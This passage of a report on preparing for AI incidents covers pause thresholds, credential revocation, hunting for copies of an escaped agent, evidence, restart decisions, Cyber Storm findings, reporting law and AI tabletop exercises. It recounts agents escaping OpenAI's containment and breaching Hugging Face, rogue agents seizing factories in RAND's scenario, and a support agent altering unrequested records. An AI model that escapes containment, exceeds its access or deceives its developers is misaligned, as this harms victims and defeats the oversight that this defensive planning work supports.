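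The best actions to approve in advance are those that work whatever the cause. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a consultancy's tabletop scenario, concerns a 35-person company that sells booking software to hotels. Its AI support agent starts changing the records of customers who never asked for help. The agent may have malfunctioned, an outsider may have stolen its access key, or a customer may have manipulated it through a support ticket. Shutting down the agent would not stop an outsider who had the key. Cancelling the key should stop the changes in all three cases, though staff would have to answer routine tickets themselves.

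### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Suppose, again with invented figures, that pausing a training run costs a developer £100,000, and that an escaped agent would do another £2 million of damage while staff investigated. Pausing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the alert is real. If most alerts are only slightly above that threshold, about 19 out of 20 pauses will be unnecessary, but the developer would still be right to make them.

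Shutting agents down without asking permission is difficult for the on-call engineer, who may annoy a senior researcher with 19 false alarms before being right once. To rehearse this social pressure, exercise control could have the head of research complain about lost work after a false alarm, then send a real alert an hour later. If the engineer then waits for permission, the authorisation to act alone is not working in practice.

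The developer can also make pauses cheaper by saving a run's progress often. If this reduces the cost of a pause to £10,000, pausing is worthwhile at a probability of only 0.5%, and staff have much less need to judge an ambiguous alert correctly within minutes.

Before any live drill, a developer can apply a proposed rule to the last three months of alerts and count how many times it would have stopped something. This takes very little effort and may show that the rule would have paused the company's main training run every week. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes how Google does something similar with people, in a role-playing exercise called Wheel of Misfortune where staff can re-create incidents from their own systems.

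Teams can then practise the actions themselves. Over a month, organisers could send an on-call team ten alerts, seven of them harmless, without saying how many are real. They would record which alerts led to a pause and how long each pause took. If the team pauses after all ten, its triggers may be too sensitive, but a team that waits for certainty will be slow in a real emergency.

At least one of these pauses should stop a real run, perhaps a small one that was due to finish that day. Otherwise, nobody will find out whether the stop command works, whether the saved progress is intact, or which other systems depended on the run.

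Those dependencies can make execution the slowest part of a response. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reported that 64% of the valid credentials it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). Some owners may never have noticed the leak, but others may have hesitated because they didn't know what would stop working if they cancelled the credential. An order to cancel 300 credentials in an hour would make that problem much worse.

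Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises companies to list the accounts and keys their AI systems use before an incident happens. They should then draw a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing. An exercise could start by asking players for that list before the first inject, because learning that it takes them two hours to find would already be useful.

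Software could make some of these decisions automatically. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research on an automated responder for industrial networks. After training on 14 days of traffic, it uses six counts of network packets to decide whether to reboot a live process. This could cut decision time to almost nothing, but a false alarm would then interrupt a factory before anyone could object. Automation is easier to justify for the action in the first row of the table, where a mistake causes one failed request.

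### Removing an intruder and stopping an agent

Responders to a cyberattack usually contain it, remove it and restore the affected systems. Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61*, a course page on an older version of NIST's incident guide, groups these steps under the heading "containment, eradication, and recovery". If criminals break into a hospital's payroll server, for example, staff disconnect it, delete the malicious software and the intruders' accounts, and rebuild the server from a clean backup.

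A company attacked by someone else's agent can follow much the same steps, but the operator also has to decide what to do with the agent.

The October guidance has two response practices, which are to "collect, retain, and analyze evidence" and to "mitigate and shut down undesired activity". Its one recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Unlike recovery from an ordinary attack, which gets the damaged systems running again, recovery from a control incident puts the system that caused the harm back into operation.

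Responders should save whatever a shutdown would destroy, stop the agents, and then analyse the evidence. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the response practices as handling the evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. Responders should not use that order as a timetable, because analysis can take weeks and the agents could continue throughout.

### Who may order a shutdown

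In an ordinary company, the security team can usually disconnect an infected laptop without much argument. But a misbehaving agent may be part of a research team's most important experiment, running on computers that another team manages and using a model that customers pay for. Each group may assume that another has the authority to shut the agent down.

Johnson reports that the agencies want AI companies to have "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

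That advice makes sense for restarting, but it could be dangerous for pausing. If the number of compromised systems doubles every 30 minutes, it would quadruple in the hour spent finding and briefing an executive. Executives can avoid this delay by reviewing the risks in advance and signing a rule that lets the on-call engineer pause a test. They will then have been involved in every pause made under that rule. Restarting can still require their approval on the day, since a delay there costs money but gives the agents no extra time.

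An exercise should check what happens when the named executive is on a plane. The deputy may know about the rule but doubt that it covers something as expensive as the company's main product. Evaluators should time how long a clear order takes and note whether anyone acts without one.

The request to stop may also come from outside the company. The agencies advise developers to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents. Organisers could test one by having a fictional victim write to the published address on a Saturday night, with a server name and a few lines from a log, and measuring how long the message takes to reach somebody who can pause the agents. The company's fast internal rules won't help the victim if the message sits in a general enquiries inbox until Monday.

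Responsibility is less clear when the company using the agent didn't develop the model. That company can end its own session, while the developer may be able to switch off the model for every customer, which is effective but extremely disruptive. NIST still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. An exercise that includes all three could expose disagreements that no official document has yet resolved.

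Organisers should also write a version in which the right person orders a shutdown and it fails. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In this version, the players might need a data centre's night staff to cut the network connection or the power. Those staff may work for another company and have no reason to trust a stranger on the phone.

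### Finding every copy

Ending an agent's session may not end the incident. Another session may be running the same model, a copy of the weights may be stored somewhere else, or the agent may have left notes and passwords that a different agent can use. Those notes and passwords can remain usable even if the developer deletes every copy of the model.

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. An agent has fewer places to leave anything behind if the developer destroys the machines after a test.

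The official inventory may miss a copy of the agent, as OpenAI's first sweep did in July. In a drill, organisers could hide several harmless programs on the company's real systems, label them as copies of the agent, and count how many the responders find. Billing records might reveal an unlisted copy, because somebody has to pay for the computers it runs on.

In a real incident, responders don't know how many copies of an agent exist, but two teams searching separately can estimate the number. Suppose one team finds 12 copies, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's copies, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would make the total about 15. Together the teams have found 14, so at least one more copy may be running. This estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams to find, which is likely if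 an agent has deliberately hidden them.

### What evidence to keep

Analysts can often rerun malicious software to see what it does. This works less well with AI agents, which may behave differently when given the same task twice. The original records are therefore more valuable, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran, the accounts it used and the exact version of the model.

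Poor records can also make a shutdown larger than necessary, because an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend everything. If a developer's records show which runs used a stolen password, it may need to stop only those. Japan AISI, the counterpart to the British institute, warns that existing incident response frameworks don't adequately deal with AI systems whose reasons for acting are hidden.

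Some evidence, including whatever is in memory, disappears when a machine loses power. CISA's November alert advises organisations to practise saving disk images, files and memory quickly. But doing this across hundreds of machines could take a while, and the agents would still be working. If the machines are virtual, responders can often disconnect them from the network and freeze each one in its current state, which stops the agent and preserves the memory. A drill would show whether the night shift knows how to do this.

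An agent with administrator access could also change the records. SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. The alert recommends sending logs to a separate system that defenders monitor and protect. Organisers could test this by altering a log on one of the players' machines and seeing whether anyone compares it with the protected copy.

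Developers will have to decide most of the details themselves for now, because NIST also lists evidence collection as future work.

### When work may resume

OpenAI's restart in July failed because staff had closed only the escape route they knew about. Someone should therefore look for others before any restart.

The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test controls before the controls go into use. They would allow AI testers only where an agent that exceeded its task couldn't harm critical systems. After an escape, this probably means starting with human testers, because nobody yet knows whether the repaired environment can hold an agent.

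A few clean test runs would not show that an agent is safe to restart. If an agent breaks its limits in one run out of 100, there is a 37% chance that the next 100 runs will all be clean. The developer would need about 300 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%. It might do better to restart the agent with less access. Earlier guidance on AI agents from ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and agencies from four other countries recommends short-lived credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, CyberScoop reports. Both would limit the damage if the agent escaped again.

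Exercises rarely leave enough time for deciding whether to restart the agents, though this may be the decision executives most need to practise. Organisers could set aside the last two hours for it. In one scenario, the head of research asks to restart by Monday because a product launch depends on the results, and the security team has checked 80% of the machines. The executive has to decide what evidence to ask for and whether to allow a smaller test first. If the executive approves the restart, exercise control should have one more alert ready, ambiguous enough that the on-call engineer might ignore it.

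## What Cyber Storm reports found about public-private coordination

A developer can stop its agents only once it knows they are causing harm, and the first evidence may be in another company's network. Since 2006, Cyber Storm has tested how companies and governments share such evidence, and the organisers' reports repeatedly describe four problems. Players struggle to see that separate incidents belong to one attack. The coordinating agency runs short of people. Companies can't get useful secret information, and many players don't know who is responsible for what.

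In the table, "main" marks a headline finding, "yes" marks a problem that players or observers clearly described, and "partly" marks a narrower version of the problem. The ratings involve some judgement.

| Edition | Connecting incidents | Overloaded coordinator | Classified information | Unclear roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (2006) | Main | Yes | Not a main finding | Main |
| II (2008) | Partly | Not a main finding | Main | Main |
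| III (2010) | Main | Partly | Yes | Main |
| V (2016) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| VII (2020) | Main | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| VIII (2022) | Yes | Not a main finding | Yes | Yes |
| IX (2024) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Main |

The table leaves out Cyber Storms IV and VI, so a problem could have eased and returned in the gaps.

### Seeing one attack instead of many

DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) found that players generally coped with a single attack but treated most incidents as separate events and had trouble working out their combined effect. This is an easy mistake when every victim sees only its own network. A railway whose ordering system has failed and a power company with faulty readings have no obvious reason to share information.

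By 2010, a national centre was collecting reports and sending out summaries. Players found these informative, but DHS's *Cyber Storm III Final Report* (2011) notes that government data often came without analysis and dealt with one type of attack at a time. Some players also assumed that the summaries drew on every available source, so they stopped looking elsewhere. Shared summaries can therefore mislead people if nobody notes what is missing from them.

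Specific reports are also more useful. DHS's *Cyber Storm V After Action Report* (2016) gives the example of a company reporting that malware has infected its business systems. The company would help much more by reporting that malware has infected over half its machines and that staff are now serving customers by hand. Some organisations in the exercise waited until they fully understood the damage before telling anyone. DHS suggests that sharing 60% of the answer can still help, as long as the sender labels it as incomplete.

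But sharing information quickly carries a risk, which the planners built into the 2016 scenario. The malware disabled infected machines when players blocked the internet addresses it used. Many players blocked them, as they normally would, and made the damage worse. An automated system that shared those addresses could have led other organisations to do the same. Recipients therefore need to know how to respond to a warning and what effects their response might have.

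The same problem appeared at a larger scale in later exercises. CISA reports that in 2020, players who scored the severity of their own incidents realised the combined attack probably deserved a higher score. In 2022, some players followed the exercise's simulated social media to learn how far the attack had spread. In 2024, countries knew their partners were under attack but knew too little to understand the whole campaign, partly because they considered much of the technical information from companies too sensitive to send abroad.

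### Too much work for the centre

In the 2006 exercise, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, was responsible for collecting and sharing technical information. The senior group advising on the crisis had too few technical experts, so it borrowed some from US-CERT. The borrowed experts gave good advice, but US-CERT then had fewer people for its main job just as it needed more.

Some of this pressure comes from the number of participants. Direct contact between all members of a group of 200 organisations would require 19,900 links. Having them all report to one centre reduces that to 200, but the centre has to handle every report. At ten minutes each, a single round would take more than 33 hours of staff time.

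In 2010, the national centre found that reports in different formats created extra work. By 2016, more companies were looking to the centre for help and wanted regular advice explaining what the technical data meant, but the centre had limited capacity to provide it.

In 2024, the staff shortage was mainly at agencies other than CISA. Some couldn't spare anyone to help score the incident's severity. CISA said most of the federal departments responsible for particular industries also lacked the knowledge and resources to coordinate a technical response. CISA worries that agencies could be equally short of staff in a real crisis, though an agency that can't spare people for an exercise might still find them for an emergency.

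### Information that companies can't receive

Intelligence agencies can sometimes warn a company without revealing how they learned of the threat. They write a classified report with a less sensitive version below a "tear line", and share only that version.

Players practised this kind of release in the 2008 exercise, in which foreign intelligence services warned of a possible physical attack that would also disrupt computer systems. American players found the right procedure and got the warning to the companies at risk. DHS's *Cyber Storm II Final Report* (2009) concludes that more frequent training would have made them faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed some participants. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) reports that some wanted better policies on classified material so they could share important information.

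Two years later, players still had trouble with security clearances, access to secure rooms and the tear-line process. The 2022 players received unclassified reports from ICE STORM, the classified companion exercise, but told CISA that agencies still took too long to release information companies could act on.

By 2024, many people at companies and state governments had security clearances but said that federal agencies still wouldn't share classified information with them. They blamed a lack of trust, though the agencies may have had other reasons. Participants from the intelligence agencies agreed that officials spent too long discussing how sensitive the information was, when much of it had come from public sources or from companies.

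Sharing could also break down after a company had reported sensitive information. Industry information-sharing bodies described passing such information from a member to the government, which then asked them not to tell their other members. The company might reasonably doubt that its report had helped anyone.

### Who is responsible for what

Every report in the table describes confusion about roles, though often about different organisations. In 2006 and 2008, players were confused about the roles of a senior advisory group and the teams that managed the government's response. In 2016, the confusion was about two newer bodies, the Unified Coordination Group and the Cyber Response Group. Companies expected the Cyber Response Group to decide how to limit the damage, but it never sent out any official communication.

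In 2022, private companies and other participants said the national plan didn't fully explain how CISA and the FBI should divide the work. In 2024, most players shared information with CISA but didn't know what the government would do with it. The government had replaced several of its coordinating bodies over the years, so experienced players had to relearn the system.

Reporting can be especially confusing for state governments. If attackers hit a state's tax, health and transport departments, the state may have to report to four federal departments, including the Treasury and the health department. Participants in 2024 wanted to send one short report to one agency, preferably CISA, and provide the details later. They also said that personal replies would encourage them to send more reports.

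### What the exercises changed

After the first Cyber Storm, DHS drew up 66 activities to address its lessons. GAO checked their progress in June 2008:

| Status | Activities |
|---|---|
| Completed, with evidence | 42 |
| Reported as completed, without enough evidence | 1 |
| Under way | 16 |
| Planned | 7 |

DHS completed a respectable 64% of the activities in a little over two years. But some of those activities were meetings, which don't necessarily solve the problems discussed. DHS also hadn't set completion dates for the 16 activities under way. GAO recommended that it schedule and finish the work, and DHS agreed.

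Some of the changes helped in later exercises. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US created a collaboration tool after the first exercise, and their emergency teams used it to share important information in the second. CISA failed to hold a planned call to brief companies during the 2020 exercise, but in 2022 it held one and explained the steps companies should take.

These improvements mostly gave people a tool or procedure they could use without anyone else changing how they worked. Releasing classified information and dividing responsibilities are harder because several agencies, each with something to lose, have to agree.

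### The national plan

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan is the government's guide to how agencies and companies should work together in a major cyberattack. Lessons from the first two Cyber Storm exercises influenced the draft, and DHS said it would use the results of the third to finish the plan, according to Nextgov's *Results of cyber drill will help shape final version of response plan* (2010).

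Cyber Storm III tested an interim version of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in September 2010. DHS had sent the plan to many participants only weeks earlier, so some didn't yet understand it in detail. Participants thought the framework was sound but the supporting procedures needed work.

The alert system was a particular problem. DHS raised the national cyber alert level twice during the exercise, but many players didn't understand why or what they should do differently. Some learned of the changes from media articles. Sonecon's *DHS urged to update preparations for multiple cyberattacks* (2022) reposts what seems to be a much older news article, in which a subcommittee complains that the government still hadn't fixed problems Cyber Storm III had exposed in the plan's threat ratings.

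When Cyber Storm V took place in March 2016, there was still no current, signed plan. Some members of the Unified Coordination Group were unsure whether the group was valid. A presidential directive set out the main agencies' roles that July, and DHS published the finished plan in December, more than six years after the interim version.

The 2016 plan was written before Congress created CISA in 2018, and private companies made little use of it in the 2022 exercise. By then Congress had told CISA to update the plan every two years. CISA published a draft revision for public comment in December 2024, but the 2016 edition was apparently still in force in December 2025, more than three years after the exercise.

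An AI developer should therefore be cautious about relying on a revised national plan to define its role. It could agree on a short procedure with CISA and the FBI now, including phone numbers, and replace it when a better one exists.

### The SolarWinds test

Four months after Cyber Storm 2020, a real attack tested the same relationships. On 13 December 2020, SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. About 18,000 customers received an affected update. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

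The planners had chosen a realistic threat. In one of the scenarios that organisations could select, a compromised supplier causes computers to trust and install a malicious update. SolarWinds had been sending out real malicious updates since March, so attackers already had a way into many networks during the exercise.

The security company FireEye discovered the attack while investigating a break-in on its own network. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from a trial copy of Orion more than six months before the disclosure. The department investigated with outside help, but nobody recognised the wider campaign. The case illustrates the first finding from 2006, because people had examined one part of the attack without seeing the rest.

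The government formed a Unified Coordination Group within days of the attack becoming public, whereas the players in August had held only an initial meeting of the group's senior members. In GAO's January 2022 review of the response, agencies said that working with companies had made their response more efficient and that a central forum had improved coordination. But they also said that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies hadn't kept enough data for investigators to use.

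The overload also occurred outside the exercises. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that CISA had lacked the staff, backup communications and secure space to respond effectively. Staff need secure space to discuss classified information, so the lack of it probably also made the third problem worse.

The seriousness of the attack might have been enough to bring the agencies together quickly in December, even without the exercise. A fuller review could have helped to show whether the exercise made a difference. In 2021, President Biden ordered a new Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with SolarWinds, but the board's first report was about a different software flaw.

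### Do exercises improve later responses?

Researchers have very little evidence on whether a cyber exercise improves the response to a later attack. Most organisers ask participants what they thought. After the 2016 Cyber Storm exercise, 96% of those who answered DHS's questionnaire said it would help them become better prepared. They valued the exercise, but most hadn't yet had a chance to find out whether they were right, and people who found it useless may have been less likely to reply.

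Many participants also told GAO in 2008 that they had updated their contact lists and improved their response capabilities. An accurate contact list is a small benefit, and it lasts only until people change jobs.

Real breaches provide some evidence that testing response plans helps. IBM's 2022 report on the cost of data breaches found an average cost of $3.26 million at companies that had a response team and regularly tested their plan, compared with $5.92 million at companies that did neither. But companies that test their plans probably spend more on security in general, so testing may explain only part of the difference. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells incident response services.

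Researchers could run a better study fairly simply by recruiting 60 similar companies and randomly choosing 30 to take part in an exercise now and the rest a year later. After six months, they would send every company an unannounced report from a fictional victim and time how long the report took to reach somebody who could act on it. This would measure only one skill, but it would show whether the exercise had a lasting effect on it.

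Without studies like this, organisers should be modest about what an exercise can achieve, because it is much easier to show that an exercise found an outdated phone number than that it improved a national response.

### Failure to learn or a harder problem?

In its report on the 2008 exercise, DHS answered criticism that findings were repeated from one exercise to the next. It called the pattern "desirable and to be expected", because each exercise was larger and more complex, and similar findings could have different causes. GAO had warned a year earlier that DHS risked repeating the same lessons if it didn't finish its work on the old ones.

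The first Cyber Storm involved about 115 organisations, which makes 6,555 possible pairs. With 200 organisations, less than twice as many, there are about three times as many pairs. New participants also have to learn things that others already know. In 2016, for example, several healthcare organisations knew little about DHS's cyber services before they joined the exercise.

The organisers also make coordination difficult on purpose. In 2008, they designed the attacks to be too severe for any one organisation to handle with its own resources. An exercise designed this way should find problems with coordination.

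This defence is strongest for overload and the difficulty of connecting incidents, which should both get worse as attacks spread to more organisations. It is much weaker for classified information and unclear roles, because federal agencies control most of the rules on both and have taken part in every exercise. First-time participants such as retailers don't explain why agencies take so long to release a warning, or why the national plan took six years to finish.

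CISA could test the explanation by reporting results for newcomers and returning organisations separately. If returning organisations connected incidents faster than newcomers, that would suggest they had learned and that growth was hiding the improvement. If both groups were equally slow, it would be more likely that the returning organisations had failed to learn.

### What changes when the company is an AI developer

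Connecting AI incidents should in one respect be easier than in Cyber Storm, where the evidence is scattered across as many as 200 organisations. If the agents come from a leading AI developer, only a handful of companies are likely to hold the records that would identify them. CISA could send each developer the same list of server addresses and stolen accounts and ask for an answer within a day. In July 2026, this might have connected the separate investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face sooner.

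The request works only if developers can search their records properly. An exercise could include a developer whose logs cover 70% of its tests. Its staff should answer that they found nothing in the tests they could search, because if they reply that their agents weren't involved, everyone else may stop asking. The request would also do little to identify somebody running an open model on their own computers.

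The developer could be overloaded instead of the government. Few people outside the company will understand the model or the test it was taking, so the same small team may have to stop the agents, advise victims and brief officials. If 40 victims each want a 15-minute call, the calls alone will take ten hours of work, before any written reports. The developer should name people who have no part in the shutdown to speak to victims. Exercise control could then send in many enquiries and see whether anyone pulls the responders away from their work, as the government did with US-CERT's experts in 2006.

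In Cyber Storm, companies want secret information that the government holds, but in an AI agent incident, some of what victims and officials need may be information that the developer considers secret, such as the abilities of an unreleased model. The developer could use the tear-line method. Victims need to know which accounts the agents used, when they used them, what they copied and whether they are still active, but probably not how the company trained the model.

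Competition makes developers more reluctant to share information about incidents with each other. A rival could learn about an unannounced model or mention the incident to customers. An industry body could remove the company's name from a warning, but that gives little anonymity in a small industry. If only four developers run tests of a certain size, the other three may be able to guess whose agents escaped.

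The greatest difference is that companies in Cyber Storm are victims, while an AI developer's own agents may have caused the harm. Even victims hesitate to report because they worry about their reputation and legal liability, and a developer in that position has stronger reasons to hesitate. It may want technical help from CISA while the FBI investigates whether anybody committed a crime.

Lawyers should therefore take part in the exercise. In 2008, a company found a solution to a widespread attack but was unsure whether it could legally share it. It explained the solution by word of mouth, possibly after a delay. Organisers could give an AI developer a similar choice. Its engineers would know how to lock the agents out of the victims' systems, but explaining the method would reveal that the agents came from the company. Evaluators would time how long the victims wait for the method.

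### Duties to report in late 2026

The October 2026 guidance is voluntary, including its advice on reporting channels for outsiders. CISA's January 2025 AI playbook also relies on voluntary sharing. Legal duties come mainly from California and the European Union.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

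The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Event | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
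| Agents break into a company, but nobody is hurt | Probably no duty | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| Agents cause serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | 15 days, if people are hurt or the harm is catastrophic | 2 days |
| Developers lose control of a model and somebody dies | 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | 10 days |

An incident like the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the Californian law. The law could still apply if the model deceived its developers to get around controls, but the deception has to materially increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking ability fits that description. The European rules may not apply either if the model is still in research and nobody has released it in the EU.

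These deadlines also wouldn't have made OpenAI act sooner. The company told the public on 21 July, a day after connecting its agents to the breach, and even the five-day deadline would have run until 25 July.

American companies may also worry that sharing information will get them into legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyber threat in the approved way, and it lets competitors exchange such information without breaking antitrust law. Server addresses and details of a stolen account would probably be covered, but records of an agent's unauthorised payments, or of the reasoning that led to them, might not be. The law protects only the sharing, so a developer could still be liable for the break-in itself.

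Companies can't assume this protection will always be in force, because Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it only temporarily that November. Before an exercise, a developer's lawyers should check whether the law is in force and write down what staff may share if it isn't. Otherwise, engineers may spend the first hours of an incident waiting for legal advice.

These rules do much less for victims than for governments. If a developer's agents break into a company, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents requires the developer to tell that company. Other laws may, for example if the agents took personal data, but a victim could still learn about the incident from the news. California must, however, let members of the public, including victims, report critical safety incidents.

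Cyber Storm's players also complained in 2024 that they received no follow-up to their reports. A developer could meet every legal deadline and still leave a small company not knowing for two weeks whether the intruder was still in its network. An AI exercise should therefore measure how long each victim waits for information it can use.

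## AI incident exercises held so far

About two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI met the FBI, the NSA and at least a dozen other technology companies to practise responding to an AI security incident. In that exercise, the AI system was the target. Other organisers have since run scenarios in which AI agents act against everyone's wishes, or in which criminals or governments use AI to attack. Nearly all of these exercises have been discussions, and several lasted only a few hours.

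### CISA's exercises on attacks against AI systems

In June 2024, CISA ran a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI security incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with private companies. CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector. More than 50 AI experts met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, where they worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how their organisations would share information about it.

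Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that CISA didn't disclose the scenario at the time, which is standard practice for tabletop exercises. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now". He also said it helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. A Cisco employee who took part came away more worried about the AI supply chain, because attackers increasingly target the open-source models and software libraries that other companies build on.

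Later that year, CISA held another exercise, this time including companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure. Participants tested a draft playbook that CISA had begun writing with the help of the first exercise. This was a sensible use of two inexpensive exercises, because the companies that would have to follow the playbook could object to it before CISA published it.

The finished playbook, which came out in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an incident involving an AI system and what CISA may do with the information. CISA also put scenarios from the exercises online, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. But the playbook doesn't include an account of what the players got wrong, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the draft failed or whether CISA fixed them.

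Both exercises were about attacks on AI systems. In such an attack, the company running the AI system is a victim and has little reason to hide what the system did. Knowing whom to call at CISA would have been much less useful to OpenAI in July 2026, at least until it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

### RAND's attack of unclear origin

In 2025, the American research organisation RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to respond to an attack before they knew who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with different players, held over two months starting that spring.

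Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise for 10 to 16 people. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

The scenario opens after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

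The main finding was that the players wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was responsible. If they thought it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese military action around Taiwan. If they thought it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If they thought it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. These responses are hard to combine, because a government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

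The players therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

In every run, players wanted to shut down the infected systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what a shutdown would do to the economy. Any shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

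After learning about the agents, the players also wanted to counterattack. Their proposals ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. A range this broad suggests that nobody had a clear idea of what would work. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks they would need to coordinate any response.

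In two runs, the players discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others worried that civilians would destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery. The players agreed that the government would need a message for the public, but they did not agree on what it should say.

### How much the RAND runs can show

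About a third of the players were current or former government officials:

| Run | Current or former officials | RAND and other analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Seven of the 17 officials were current or former "principals", the most senior group. Only the fourth run had only officials as players, so it is the best evidence of how a real committee might react. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. The disagreement about China is still fairly convincing, because Smith and colleagues report that every group debated who was responsible and wanted to know before choosing a response.

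The exercise is weaker evidence about how people would recognise a rogue agent. RAND's series is called "Day After AGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, so anyone invited would suspect an AI from the start. The second turn also revealed the culprit whatever the players had done in the first. The exercise therefore showed that officials would want to know who was responsible, but not whether any agency could find out within a week.

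RAND is considering future runs in which players can quickly analyse and attribute the attack, to see how much this helps. It could also keep the same opening but tell one group that China was responsible, another that it was terrorists, and a third that it was a rogue agent. Each group would then say which of its first decisions it regretted. If players regretted isolating the data centres in only one version, that would be a good reason to approve the action in advance.

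Including an AI company in such exercises would also be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations after discussing stolen credentials, while RAND's players had only each other and their briefings. Some players noticed this problem, saying that most AI experts work in the private sector and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

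### A possible loss of control at an AI company

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, set its scenario much closer to the start of an incident. At a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025, it gave players ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI, according to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

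Players represented organisations such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. Having people play China means someone can respond to the American players' moves. But it may also shift the discussion from the AI system to rivalry between countries, which national security experts already know how to discuss.

The institute concluded that current crisis response models may not work given the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. These impressions are reasonable, but the institute's short summary doesn't describe the decisions that led to them or give the number of participants.

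The roles it names also don't include the AI company. If nobody played the company, the government players couldn't ask whether the system was still running, which would be the most obvious way to check an ambiguous report. An exercise could let them ask and have the company give an honest but wrong answer, as OpenAI might have done in early July 2026.

In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the exercise to explore how AI might develop and affect security. It advises governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately, though it calls the findings preliminary. This kind of exercise is more useful for helping governments decide which emergencies to prepare for than for testing whether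 they are prepared.

### Criminals using a government-backed model

RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran three tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France about criminals misusing AI. At each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the sessions.

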